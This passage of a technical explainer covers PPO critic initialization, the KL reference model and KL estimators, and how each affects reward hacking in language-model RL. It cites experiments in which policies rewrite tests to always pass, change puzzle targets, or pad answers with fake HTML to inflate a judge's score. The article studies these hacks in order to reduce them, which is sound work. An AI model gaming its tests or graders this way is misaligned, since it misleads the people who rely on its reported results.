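With the bad critic, the first token of a wrong answer gets a positive advantage at either value of λ. Subtracting the batch's mean advantage does not fix this. At λ = 1, the mean over all tokens is 1.5, so the first token's advantage is still 0.5 after the subtraction.

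Setting λ = 1 limits the damage because every answer to the prompt gets the same error at the first token. The right answer's advantage there is still 2 higher than the wrong one's, as it is with a correct critic. Over many rollouts the error cancels out and only makes the updates noisier. At λ = 0.95, that gap shrinks to 0.012, because the final score reaches the first token with a weight of only 0.95¹⁰⁰ (about 0.006). Nearly all of the advantage then comes from the critic's predictions for later tokens. Errors in those predictions can depend on which token the policy chose, so they may not cancel out.

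### The reward model or the supervised model

Many pipelines start the critic as a copy of the reward model, since both networks read a text and output a number. But the reward model learned to score only finished answers. Huang and colleagues printed its output after every token of one summary. It begins at −4.87, stays negative for most of the text, and reaches 0.65 at the end marker. In all their reward models, outputs before the end marker were almost always negative. Their critic is a full copy of the reward model, so it starts with the same negative outputs for unfinished text.

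The usual alternative is to start from the supervised model (the policy before reinforcement learning) and add a new value head. In an earlier post on OpenAI's 2019 code, Huang and colleagues report that the value head's weights and bias start at zero, whereas the reward model's output weights start at random. The value network therefore predicts zero for every input at first. The same code rescales the reward so that the model's answers before reinforcement learning receive an average reward of zero, which makes zero the correct average prediction. If the reward were scaled to a different average, these initial predictions would be wrong on average.

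"Initialized from the reward model" can also describe different procedures. In the *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), which documents a family of chat models, the critic starts as a copy of the reward model without its output layer, then trains for 50 iterations while the policy stays frozen.

The evidence on which start is better is mixed. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a 7B model with PPO in *AlpacaFarm*, a simulator in which language models stand in for human annotators. In preliminary experiments, starting the value network from the reward model "worked much better" for maximizing the reward model's score than starting it from the supervised model, but they give no numbers. They used λ = 1, so by the argument above, the benefit probably came from less noisy updates rather than a better average direction.

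The InternLM2 experiment showed a similar benefit. For about the first 20 iterations, the critic that started from the reward model unexpectedly had larger errors than one that started from the supervised model. After that, its errors were consistently smaller, and the policy earned more reward. This suggests that the reward model's internal features help more than its initial predictions do.

*Tulu 3* (2024) compared ways to initialize the value network in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Initializing it from a general reward model gave the highest score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and a higher average across benchmarks. Adding the reward model's scores to the verifiable reward worked less well than using the verifiable reward alone. A run with purely verifiable rewards can therefore still use a reward model to initialize its value network.

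Zheng and colleagues found that the value network's starting point affected only early numerical stability in their chat runs. The network converged to similar results whether it started from the reward model or from the supervised model with a random value head. They still recommend training the value network before the policy.

### Long answers and critic warm-up

The value network's starting point mattered far more when answers were long. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) trained a 32B model on competition mathematics, where the model reasons at length before it answers. It first used the usual settings, with a value network copied from the reward model and λ = 0.95. Soon after training began, the answers became much shorter and accuracy fell.

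The checker graded only the final answer, so short responses earned no extra reward. Yuan and colleagues traced the collapse to the critic, whose predictions rose as the response became more complete, as in the numerical example. Each rise added to the advantage, most of all for early tokens.

They do not fully explain why this shortens answers. One plausible mechanism is that a token that brings the answer closer to its end raises the critic's next prediction, which gives that token an immediate positive δ. When λ is below 1, the final score for a wrong answer, hundreds of tokens later, does little to offset that δ.

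Their remedy, value pretraining, has the frozen policy generate answers and trains the critic to predict the actual final scores, with λ = 1. The critic's error first falls quickly, which they interpret as learning the range of the scores, then more slowly as the critic learns which tokens lead to better answers. During the run, they also kept λ = 1 for the critic's training targets but used a lower λ for the policy.

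With both value network pretraining and separate λ values, accuracy on competition problems was 41.9%, against 5.6% for ordinary PPO. With pretraining alone, it was 29.4%. In another test, 50, 100 and 150 steps of pretraining led to accuracies of 20.6%, 30.1% and 25.1% after 100 steps of policy training. The paper attributes the drop at 150 steps to overfitting, though single scores this close could also differ by chance.

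Starting the value network well matters even when the policy and critic use separate λ values. Yuan and colleagues argue that using a different λ for the policy adds no bias, whatever the critic predicts, but their derivation removes only the prediction V(s_t). When the policy's λ is below 1, the advantage still includes predictions for later tokens, and errors in those can bias the policy's updates.

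*VAPO* (2025), a follow-up from the same company, ByteDance, supports this. It makes seven changes to PPO and scored 60 on the same kind of mathematics. With only value pretraining removed, it scored 11, close to ordinary PPO's 5. Removing any other single change lowered the score less. The full recipe scored 60 or 61 in three repeated runs, so seed noise probably doesn't explain the 49-point gap.

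Experiments with agents, which act over many turns, suggest the same. In *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026), the policy collapsed immediately when the critic was randomly initialized and had no warm-up. Either a warm-up phase or a calibrated start prevented the collapse, and the policy learned faster with the calibrated start because its updates could begin at once.

*EVPO* (2026) separates the effect of the critic's early predictions from the other effects of a warm-up. On two puzzle games, one PPO variant trained only the critic for 200 steps. Another trained the policy and critic together from the start, but for the first 25 or 50 steps it used the batch's average return as the baseline instead of the critic's predictions. Both variants did better than ordinary PPO with the same seed. The second variant gave the critic no extra training, so the critic's early predictions must have been harmful.

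The warm-up has no standard length. *EasyPPO* (2026) uses 30 steps, *VAPO* and InternLM2 use 50, and *EVPO* uses 200. The amount of data per step also differs between pipelines, so these step counts are not directly comparable.

### What a critic's start could do to hacking

No published experiment appears to have tested how the value network's initialization affects the hacking rate. Yuan and colleagues set the KL coefficient to zero, arguing that a rule-based reward cannot be hacked the way a reward model can. They did not check for hacks, and *Verifier Errors in RLVR* shows that a policy can also exploit an automatic checker.

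A critic copied from a flawed reward model may share its errors. Suppose the reward model adds 2 points to any answer that opens with flattery, and the answer has 101 tokens. With a critic that always predicts zero, the flattering first token gets an advantage of only 0.012 at λ = 0.95, because the extra score arrives at the end. If a copied critic raises its prediction by 2 as soon as the flattery appears, that token gets an advantage of 2, about 170 times as much, which would let PPO find the exact token that triggers the error.

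This derivation depends on how the reward model scores unfinished text. At λ = 1, the two critics give the token the same advantage. The copied critic's better credit assignment would also help PPO reinforce honest improvements, so it would not necessarily raise the share of hacks.

The closest experimental evidence comes from *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), which froze a trained critic and used its predictions as the only reward for further training in mathematics. When the reward was the critic's continuous score, the policy at first outperformed ordinary PPO but then lost that advantage. A policy can evidently optimize a critic's score past the point where doing so helps. But the critic supplied the reward in that experiment, whereas in ordinary PPO it only helps assign credit for a reward that comes from elsewhere.

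Faster learning could also make hacking appear earlier. Dubois and colleagues measured the benefit of the reward-model start using the proxy reward, and performance in their PPO runs typically peaked very early in training. If one start only takes the policy through the same changes sooner, it will show more hacking at step 200 without being more prone to hacking at a given level of reward. Comparing the runs at equal proxy reward, as well as at equal steps, would help show whether a start makes hacking more likely or only speeds up learning.

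A badly initialized value network can cause the opposite mistake, where a failure to learn is taken for a hack. *VAPO* describes collapsed PPO runs in which the model answered directly without reasoning. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* uses a loose criterion that counts such answers as hacking, so a bad initialization could raise the hacking rate measured this way even though the policy had found no exploit. The reward curve should help distinguish the two cases, because a successful hack raises the measured reward.

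Countermeasures that change the reward can also change the critic's starting point. The InternLM2 Technical Report, for example, describes repairing the reward model after each round of training with 20 to 100 preference pairs that illustrated the latest hack. If a pipeline copies its critic from the reward model, a run with the repaired model differs from the baseline in both its reward and its initial critic. If the pipeline keeps copying the old reward model, the critic may still predict high scores for the hack and, at λ below 1, reinforce the tokens that lead to it until training corrects the error. Bounded rewards create a similar mismatch when a critic that starts out predicting raw scores of 3 or 4 has to learn rewards between 0 and 1.

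A useful control would be to warm up a separate critic for each run on that run's own reward, with the policy frozen, until both critics predict returns about equally well. Explained variance, the share of the variation in returns that a critic predicts, is a convenient way to compare them. It is 1 for perfect predictions and falls below zero when the critic predicts worse than a constant would.

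### What GRPO leaves out

GRPO avoids all of these choices because it has no critic. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that this also saves the memory for a second network, usually about as large as the policy. But switching from PPO to GRPO removes the critic's initialization, warm-up and learning rate, as well as λ, all at once.

Those settings can change which algorithm looks better. With the shorter length limit, Yuan and colleagues measured accuracies of 5.6% for ordinary PPO, 35.8% for GRPO, and 41.9% for PPO with a pretrained critic and separate λ values. The same settings could also distort a comparison of reward hacking. If the PPO run collapsed, it might hack less than GRPO only because it learned less.

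Some comparisons of reward hacking across algorithms don't include any that use a critic. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds large differences between GRPO and two related algorithms, DAPO and RLOO, but all three calculate their baselines from groups of rollouts, so the results can't be used to judge the effect of critic initialization.

Two PPO runs may differ in their critics even when the comparison is about something else. *T1* (2026), which trains agents to work in a computer terminal, describes one run with a finely graded reward and another with a pass-or-fail reward. The first run started with a critic already trained for one full pass over a dataset, while the second started with a critic that had no such training. Any difference in the agents' behavior could come from the reward, the critic or both.

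## Which model should the policy be held close to?

The reference model for the KL penalty is usually the supervised model that reinforcement learning starts from. Developers could also use an earlier base model, a moving average of the policy's weights, or a periodically updated copy of the policy. Some drop the penalty. The choice matters for studies of reward hacking because the penalty discourages the policy from moving away from the reference model's behavior, which can include hacks.

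### What the penalty preserves

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the usual reason for the penalty, that a policy trained only on a learned reward may exploit the reward model's errors. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text the reward model learned to score. Both reasons depend on the reference model behaving well.

For a single prompt, let π(y) be the policy's probability of giving answer y. When the policy maximizes its average reward minus the KL penalty, R(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) has the same value for every answer y, which gives the closed-form optimum

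π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026), which derives the formula, describes the result as preserving the base policy while tilting it exponentially by the reward.

To see what this means for hacking, divide the probability of a hack h by that of an honest solution s:

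π*(h) / π*(s) = ( π_ref(h) / π_ref(s) ) · exp( (R(h) − R(s)) / β )

If the checker gives both answers full marks, the exponential equals 1 and β drops out. The optimal policy then has the same ratio of hacks to honest solutions as the reference model, however strong the penalty is.

Suppose reference model A hacks a problem in 0.1% of its answers and reference model B hacks it in 2%. Both solve it honestly in 5% of their answers and fail in the rest. Hacks and honest solutions score 1, and failures score 0.

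| β | Hacking rate at the optimum, reference A | Hacking rate at the optimum, reference B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | 4.9% |
| 0.25 | 1.5% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 2.0% | 29% |

Lowering β turns failures into passing answers, but hacks and honest solutions increase by the same factor, so there is still one hack for every 50 honest solutions with A and 20 for every 50 with B. In the last row, both are already close to their maximum. As β approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring answers that the reference supports, in the same proportions as the reference.

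A good reference model helps much less if the hack scores higher than honest work, which can happen when the reward model is flawed. If the hack scores 1.5 in this example, then at β = 0.1 the ratio of hacks to honest answers grows by a factor of 148, and hacks make up about 75% of answers with A as the reference and 98% with B.

Real training runs also stop before they reach the optimum and may not move directly towards it. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that simple policy-gradient training can drive the probability of the best answer close to zero while the average reward keeps rising. This happens because a common, fairly good answer gains probability faster than a rarer, better one, whose probability then falls. In the paper's construction, the collapse happens even though the starting model gives the best answer at least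 one time in six, and it happens with or without a KL penalty towards that model. A penalty weak enough to permit a near-optimal policy counteracts the collapse only after the probability of the best answer is almost zero.

Their theorem is about optimization, and "best" means best by the measured reward, so the effect it describes could increase or reduce hacking. A shortcut that earns partial credit could displace honest solutions, but a rare hack that earns the most reward could also disappear.

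### One per cent of hacking examples

*Countdown-Code* measures hacking directly and shows how much the starting model matters. The policy solves an arithmetic puzzle by editing two files. One holds the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and the other holds the test. The policy can fill in a correct expression, change the target to an easier one, or rewrite the test so that it always passes. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues count an answer as a hack if it passes the test without solving the original puzzle.

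They first trained eight models with GRPO, without a supervised stage. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack, while the other six got better at the puzzle.

Next they added a common preparatory step, fine-tuning the models on worked answers before reinforcement learning. They collected about 16,000 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini and used the 15,599 that passed the test. When o4-mini could not find a solution, it had sometimes tampered with the files instead, so about 1.2% of the examples (fewer than 200) were hacks. The fine-tuned models still hacked at a rate near zero. Once reinforcement learning began, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B reached hacking rates of 80 to 90%, and over 96% in the final evaluation. But Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%.

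To test whether the resistant models resisted only because they had seen too few hacks, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on datasets of 2,000 examples each, of which 5, 10 or 20% were hacks. Llama-3.2-3B eventually hacked about 80% of the time at every ratio, but got there sooner at the higher ones. With 5% hacks, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40%, while at the higher ratios both reached 45 to 52%.

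The examples also affected which hack the policy learned. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked after fine-tuning on o4-mini's answers, it almost always rewrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target instead.

When Khalifa and colleagues removed the hacking examples before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and then ran identical reinforcement learning, hacking stayed near zero throughout. The policy solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than in any other condition. They compared this filter with three interventions during reinforcement learning, all starting from the contaminated model:

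- Instructions not to touch the test reduced hacking fastest, but the stricter version drove true performance to zero and the milder one left it near 40%.
- Inoculation prompting lowered true performance early in training, and it recovered only in part.
- Subtracting 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward of a hack worked more slowly, but true performance kept improving. Larger penalties suppressed hacking better.

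All of these kept the hacking rate below 20%. The penalty also reduced hacking on other coding problems. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 38% to 15%.

It is slightly surprising that the penalties worked at all, because a penalized hack still earned at least 0.25 while a failure earned nothing. If a group contains only hacks and failures, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels such a penalty, so the penalty can discourage hacking only in groups that also contain an honest solution. This follows from GRPO's formula if we ignore the small reward for correct formatting.

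### The starting policy or the reference?

Filtering the supervised data changes the policy that reinforcement learning starts from. If the pipeline uses the same model as its reference, filtering changes the reference too. *Countdown-Code* shows that the supervised stage matters, but its published hyperparameters include neither a KL coefficient nor a reference model, so the result does not separate the effect of changing the starting policy from the effect of changing the reference.

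The starting policy determines which answers training samples first, and therefore which ones it can reinforce, even without a KL penalty. The KL penalty on each answer depends on the reference model. Of the two, only the reference model affects the closed-form optimum, but the starting policy probably has the larger effect in a short run with a small β.

An experimenter could separate the effect of the starting model from that of the reference model with two more runs. One would start from the contaminated model and use the clean one as its reference, and the other would start from the clean model and use the contaminated one. Suppose the contaminated model hacks 1.2% of the time and the clean one 0.01%. If all hacks are counted as a single kind of answer, a policy that hacks nearly always receives an average penalty of about 4.4β with the contaminated reference and 9.2β with the clean one.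 At β = 0.1, these penalties are 0.44 and 0.92, which are large compared with a reward of 1. At β = 0.001, both are below 0.01, so swapping the reference would hardly change the incentive.

The same arithmetic is the best argument for using an earlier base model as the reference. Six of the eight models did not learn to hack when Khalifa and colleagues trained them directly, so using a copy from before fine-tuning would heavily penalize the hacks that fine-tuned models pick up. From the first step, it would also penalize everything useful that the policy learned in the supervised stage, such as the answer format. *Countdown-Code* does not test this option.

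### References that move

A fixed reference can slow learning in long runs. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. As the policy improved, the KL term increasingly dominated the loss and the updates shrank, even though β was only 0.0001. Whenever validation scores fell or stopped improving, NVIDIA replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy and restarted the optimizer.

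Validation scores had fallen by the end of the first stage, but rose again after a reset with otherwise unchanged settings. Later resets coincided with other changes, including more rollouts per prompt. The experiment measured task performance. Because each reset also restarted the optimizer, the experiment does not isolate the effect of the new reference.

A moving average changes the reference gradually instead. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, update its weights by

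θ_ref ← η θ_ref + (1 − η) θ

where θ are the policy's current weights. Their best setting was η = 0.99 with an update every ten steps. After 500 steps, the starting model still makes up about 60% of this average, so the reference moves slowly. On questions that a 3B model answered with a search engine, the moving average raised GRPO's mean accuracy from 31.2% to 34.8%. Changing how the pipeline calculated the KL penalty then raised it to 42.3%, so the choice of reference accounted for the smaller part of the gain. These are again measures of task performance.

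Zhang and Ba also found that they needed a small KL penalty to prevent collapse when training all of the model's weights. Other models, such as GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3, were trained without a KL penalty, while Kimi K2 was trained with one. NVIDIA argues that the case for removing the penalty applies mainly to base models without supervised fine-tuning, because they have to change a great deal before they reason well.

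The drawback of a moving reference is that the policy incurs no penalty for repeating a hack once the hack is part of the reference. If a hack scores 0.1 more than an honest solution and β = 0.3, the closed-form optimum multiplies the ratio of hacks to honest solutions by 1.4 with a fixed reference. If the developer resets the reference after each stage and every stage converges, six stages multiply it by 7.4. If the developer closes the loophole halfway through, the penalty would slow down the unlearning of the hack. Resets nevertheless helped in the experiments on reward models.

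### Do flat optima make the reward more accurate?

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue that reward hacking often means climbing a narrow peak in the proxy reward, where a small change in the answer makes a large difference to the score. They argue that penalizing large gradients steers training towards flat optima, where small changes to the policy's weights barely affect the reward, and that similar answers therefore rarely get very different scores. If the true reward changes smoothly between similar answers, the proxy is wrong whenever it gives similar answers very different scores.

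The last step gives a lower bound on the proxy's excess loss, which is how much worse it predicts preferences than the true reward would:

excess loss ≥ 2 ( σ(K) − σ(Lδ) )² · P

Here P is the probability that two sampled answers are within a distance δ of each other but differ in proxy score by more than K, and σ is the sigmoid function. The true reward can differ by at most Lδ over that distance, and K must be larger than Lδ. For example, if K = 2 and Lδ = 0.5, the excess loss is at least 0.13P.

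The theory applies to policies whose answers are points in a continuous space with normally distributed noise. Language models choose discrete tokens, and it isn't clear how to measure the distance between two answers. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also acknowledge that the method could lead the policy to a region where the proxy is flat but wrong. The gradient also shrinks when a policy's rollouts become near copies of one another, so a small gradient can indicate entropy collapse as well as a flat optimum.

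They looked for the predicted link in summarization runs that reset the reference every 200 steps. A large "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement, and the policy trained on a smaller reward model fitted to the gold model's preferences. After each reset, the gradient grew as the reward climbed. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank, and so did the sharpness of the optimum and the smaller reward model's error. The three moved together, but this doesn't show that one caused the others.

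The comparison with a fixed reference is stronger evidence. The table gives the percentage of summaries that the gold model rated above a reference summary.

| Model | Before RL | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO, resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

Under the closed form, repeated resets should lead to the same policy as a weaker fixed penalty. For the 1B model, Ackermann and colleagues compared resets at β = 0.3 with a fixed reference at β = 0.06. By step 1,200, the proxy reward was similar in both runs, roughly as predicted, but the gold reward was significantly higher with resets. Comparing gold rewards at similar proxy reward is close to a direct measurement of hacking, and here it shows that the policy with resets exploited the proxy less.

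Ackermann and colleagues attribute this to flatter optima. Huang, Jiang and colleagues offer another reason resets might help. If the reference is always recent, the penalty can be strong without preventing the policy from improving, and the policy doesn't stop producing good answers during training. They prove this for simplified policies with fixed features. The two explanations are compatible, and the summarization experiment does not test one against the other.

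### Gradient regularization against a KL penalty

Ackermann and colleagues then dropped the reference altogether and maximized

E[R] − γ ‖∇J‖²

where ∇J is the gradient of the average reward with respect to the policy's weights and γ sets the strength of the penalty. To estimate its effect, they calculate the gradient, shift the weights slightly along it, and calculate it again on the same rollouts. They compared this method with a KL penalty in three settings, all using Qwen2.5 models.

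| Setting and measure | Size | No regularization | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, win rate (%) | 0.5B | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| | 1.5B | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| | 3B | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| School mathematics with a rule-based reward, accuracy (%) | 0.5B | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| | 1.5B | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| School mathematics with a language model as judge, accuracy (%) | 0.5B | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
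| | 1.5B | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

Hacking is clearest in the last setting. Without regularization, the policy filled its answers with extra brackets and made-up HTML tags. The judge's scores rose sharply while accuracy collapsed, and the 1.5B model ended far below the 37.5% it had scored before training. In the rule-based setting, Ackermann and colleagues use "hacking" more loosely, for a policy that focuses on the easy reward for correct formatting at the expense of correct answers. In the chat results, quality is as judged by another language model.

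Whether gradient regularization beats a KL penalty depends on how well the KL penalty was tuned, which differs between settings. The chat experiments tested five values of β for the KL penalty and three of γ for gradient regularization on each of the smaller models, and two values of β and one of γ on the 3B model. The learning rate was also tuned for each method. The chat comparison is fair because the KL penalty was tuned at least as much as gradient regularization.

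But the advantage is small. Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole 1.5B pipeline, including supervised training and the reward model, three times. Gradient regularization beat the KL penalty by 3.2, 1.6 and 1.7 percentage points, while the KL penalty's win rate ranged from 25.1% to 38.5% across the repetitions. In the third repetition, reference resets beat both. All the chat runs used early stopping, so they compare good checkpoints and provide little evidence of how much each policy would have hacked later.

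In the two mathematics settings, they reused β and γ values from the chat experiments without tuning them. They tried two learning rates for gradient regularization and for the unregularized runs, but don't report doing so for the KL runs. With a rule-based reward, the 0.5B model did worse with the KL penalty than with no penalty. β = 0.05 was evidently too high there, since lowering it towards zero would have recovered the unregularized run's 52.1%.

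There was no particular reason to expect the value of β to suit the judge setting either. The runs used Dr. GRPO, which doesn't rescale rewards, so the effective β depended on the scale of each reward. Gradient regularization led by 17 points with the 0.5B model, far more than the spread between its three seeds, and by 12 points in a single run with the 1.5B model. These results are good evidence that gradient regularization can prevent this hack, but they don't show that it does so better than a KL penalty with a well-chosen β.

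### KL from which model?

Papers often report how far the policy moved as "KL from the reference", but two such figures are comparable only if the references are the same. If a policy ends up hacking in 96% of its answers, and we again count all hacks as one kind of answer, its KL divergence is 4.1 from a reference that hacked 1.2% of the time and 8.7 from one that hacked 0.01% of the time. The final behaviour is identical, but the policy appears to have moved less than half as far in the first case.

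Resets distort the figure further because each one sets it back to zero. Suppose a policy's hacking rate rises from 1% to 10%, then to 50% and then to 90%, and the developer resets the reference at 10% and at 50%. The divergence from the current reference at the end of each stage is 0.14, 0.51 and 0.37. The final policy's divergence from the original model is 3.82. Adding up the three stages still gives only 1.02, because the KL divergences of successive stages do not generally sum to the total divergence. A moving average has a similar effect, since the reference follows the policy and keeps the reported divergence low.

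A low KL divergence from a moving reference shows only that the policy has changed little recently. Ackermann and colleagues avoid this problem in their summarization experiment by plotting the gold reward against the divergence from the initial model for every method, including the runs with resets. This puts all runs on the same scale, as long as they start from the same model.

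## How is the KL penalty estimated, and does the estimate push the right way?

The training pipeline estimates how far the policy has drifted from the reference model using only the tokens the policy sampled. Three formulas are common, and the estimate can enter training in two places. Some combinations of formula and place keep the policy near the reference model, one has no effect on average, and others can push the policy away. The experiments comparing these combinations measured reward, accuracy or KL divergence, so conclusions about their effect on reward hacking are inferences.

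### Three formulas and two places

For each sampled token, let r be the reference model's probability for that token divided by the policy's. If r is below 1, the policy now favours the token more than the reference model does. John Schulman, the lead author of the original PPO paper, described three estimates in a blog post:

k1 = −log r

k2 = (log r)² / 2

k3 = r − 1 − log r

k1 is the quantity inside the definition of the KL divergence, so its average over the policy's own tokens is exactly the KL divergence. For a single token it can be negative, and it varies a lot. k3 adds r − 1, which averages zero because the reference model's probabilities sum to 1. The average therefore stays correct, while the estimate can never be negative and is less noisy when the two models are close. k2 can't be negative either, but its average only approximates the KL divergence.

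A pipeline puts the KL estimate "in the reward" if it subtracts β times the estimate from the reward and treats the estimate as a fixed number, like a reward model's score. It puts the estimate "in the loss" if it adds β times the estimate to the training loss and differentiates it with respect to the policy's weights. PPO pipelines traditionally put k1 in the reward, and GRPO puts k3 in the loss.

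### An example with two tokens

Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, A and B. The policy gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the reference model gives each 0.5.

| Token | r | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.56 | 0.588 | 0.173 | 0.143 |
| B | 5 | −1.609 | 1.295 | 2.391 |
| Average over the policy's tokens | 1 | 0.368 | 0.285 | 0.368 |

The true KL divergence is 0.368, so k1 and k3 are both right on average and k2 is too low. (k3 is no less noisy than k1 here, because the two models are far apart.)

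Training uses the gradient of the penalty, though, not its value. Let z be the logit of A minus the logit of B, so raising z makes A more likely. The gradient of the true KL divergence with respect to z is 0.198. Because this gradient is positive, minimizing the penalty lowers z and brings the policy back towards equal probabilities. The next table gives the average gradient for each combination.

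| Estimate and place | Average gradient | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | 0.198 | Correct |
| k2 in the loss | 0.198 | Correct |
| k3 in the loss | 0.400 | Towards the reference, twice as strongly |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | None |
| k2 in the reward | −0.101 | Away from the reference |
| k3 in the reward | −0.202 | Away from the reference |

The penalties on the two tokens explain the negative values. As a penalty in the reward, k3 penalizes B by 2.391 and A by only 0.143. Training then makes B rarer, even though the policy already chooses B less often than the reference model does. k1 instead gives B a bonus of 1.609, which pushes the policy to use B more. k2 and k3 are positive whether the policy uses a token more or less than the reference model does, so in the reward they can penalize a move back towards the reference model.

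### Why an unbiased estimate can have a biased gradient

The KL divergence is an average over tokens that the policy itself samples. Changing the policy's weights changes the value of the estimate for each token, and it also changes how often the policy samples each token. For an unbiased estimate k, the gradient therefore has two parts:

∇KL = E[∇k] + E[k · ∇log π]

Putting the estimate in the loss gives only the first part of the gradient, because automatic differentiation does not pass through the sampling step, while putting it in the reward gives only the second. An unbiased estimate guarantees that the two parts add up to the correct gradient, but either part alone can be wrong.

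For k1, the first part is the average of ∇log π, which is zero because raising the probability of some tokens lowers the probability of others by the same total amount. The second part is then the whole gradient, so k1 works in the reward and does nothing in the loss. For k3 in the example, the two parts are 0.400 and −0.202. They add up to the correct 0.198, but a pipeline that uses only one gets the wrong gradient.

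k2 is the reverse case. Its average is wrong, but its derivative is log(π/π_ref) · ∇log π, and the average of that expression is exactly the gradient of the KL divergence.

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, derive these results for the loss and point out the mistake in several papers and open-source projects. They also show that, for a single choice, the average gradient of k3 in the loss is the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π), the divergence with the two models swapped. Most papers call this the forward KL and the usual KL(π ‖ π_ref) the reverse KL, but Tang and Munos use "reverse" for the swapped version, so writing out the order is safer.

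Both divergences are zero when the policy equals the reference model, so k3 in the loss is still a working penalty. Combined with a reward, however, it leads to a different optimum:

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (c − R(y))

where c is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The usual penalty instead multiplies π_ref(y) by exp(R(y)/β).

Tang and Munos argue that this penalty is a side effect of reducing noise. Multiplying the extra term r − 1 in k3 by any number λ leaves the estimate unbiased, but when the estimate is used in the loss, its gradient becomes λ times that of the forward KL. Setting λ to 0 gives k1 and removes the penalty. Setting it to 2 doubles the penalty, and a negative λ would push the policy away from the reference model. A developer could therefore change the strength or even the sign of the penalty while believing the change affected only the noise.

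Tang and Munos call the common implementation a bug, but Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) treat it more as a design choice in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*. They show that k3 corresponds to a version of the KL divergence for quantities that need not sum to 1, and they derive a correct loss for each direction of the divergence. The disagreement is partly about what the developer intended. A developer may have good reasons to want the forward KL, but one who states the usual objective and trains with k3 in the loss has optimized a different objective.

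### Long answers

The policy makes one choice in the example, but hundreds or thousands in a real answer. Pipelines usually calculate the estimate for each token and add up the results. When this sum is used in the loss, it leaves out each token's effect on the tokens after it.

Suppose the policy and the reference model both begin an answer with A half the time and B the other half. After A, the rest of the policy's answer has a KL divergence of 2 from the reference model, and after B it has none. A token-by-token loss has no effect on the first choice, because the two models agree there. But the full gradient for that choice is 0.5, which discourages A because A leads to the divergence. Putting k1 in the reward can capture this effect, because an early token also receives the penalties from later tokens.

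k2 in the loss and k1 in the reward are therefore equivalent for a single choice but not for a long answer. k3 has a further problem. Tang and Munos show that its token-by-token version in the loss does not follow even part of the gradient of a standard divergence over whole answers, because the policy writes the preceding text while the reference model supplies the probabilities for the next token.

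The missing effect could matter for reward hacking. A hack may start with a harmless line that the reference model also writes often, then continue with text that the reference model rarely writes. A penalty on the whole answer would discourage the opening line as well as the text that follows. No experiment cited here tests this.

Tang and Munos measured the effect in two settings. In the first, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers. At β = 0.001, k3 in the loss and a correct token-level gradient produced similar rewards for a given KL divergence from the starting model. k1 in the loss was the least efficient at every β, as expected if it applies no penalty. The policy stayed close to the starting model in these runs, and the two directions of the KL divergence are nearly equal at such small distances.

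In the second setting, the 8B model was trained only to imitate a 70B model by minimizing the KL divergence between them. The two models started far apart. The correct token-level gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while using k3 in the loss barely reduced it. Gradients for whole answers reduced it faster than the token-level gradient, especially with noise reduction. The second setting may be more informative about hacking than the first, because a policy that goes from rarely hacking to almost always hacking also moves far from its reference model. However, the experiment measured only divergence.

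### Four configurations in training

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared k1 and k3 in both places but did not test k2. The main runs trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems, with β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. The pipeline sampled five rollouts per prompt at temperature 1, and each rollout's baseline was the average score of the other four. The reference was always the starting model, and the outcome measured was accuracy.

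| Configuration | What happened |
|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Stable |
| k3 in the loss | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Unstable at some values of β for Qwen, and at every value except 0.1 for Llama |
| k3 in the reward | Partial or complete collapse at every β, for both models |

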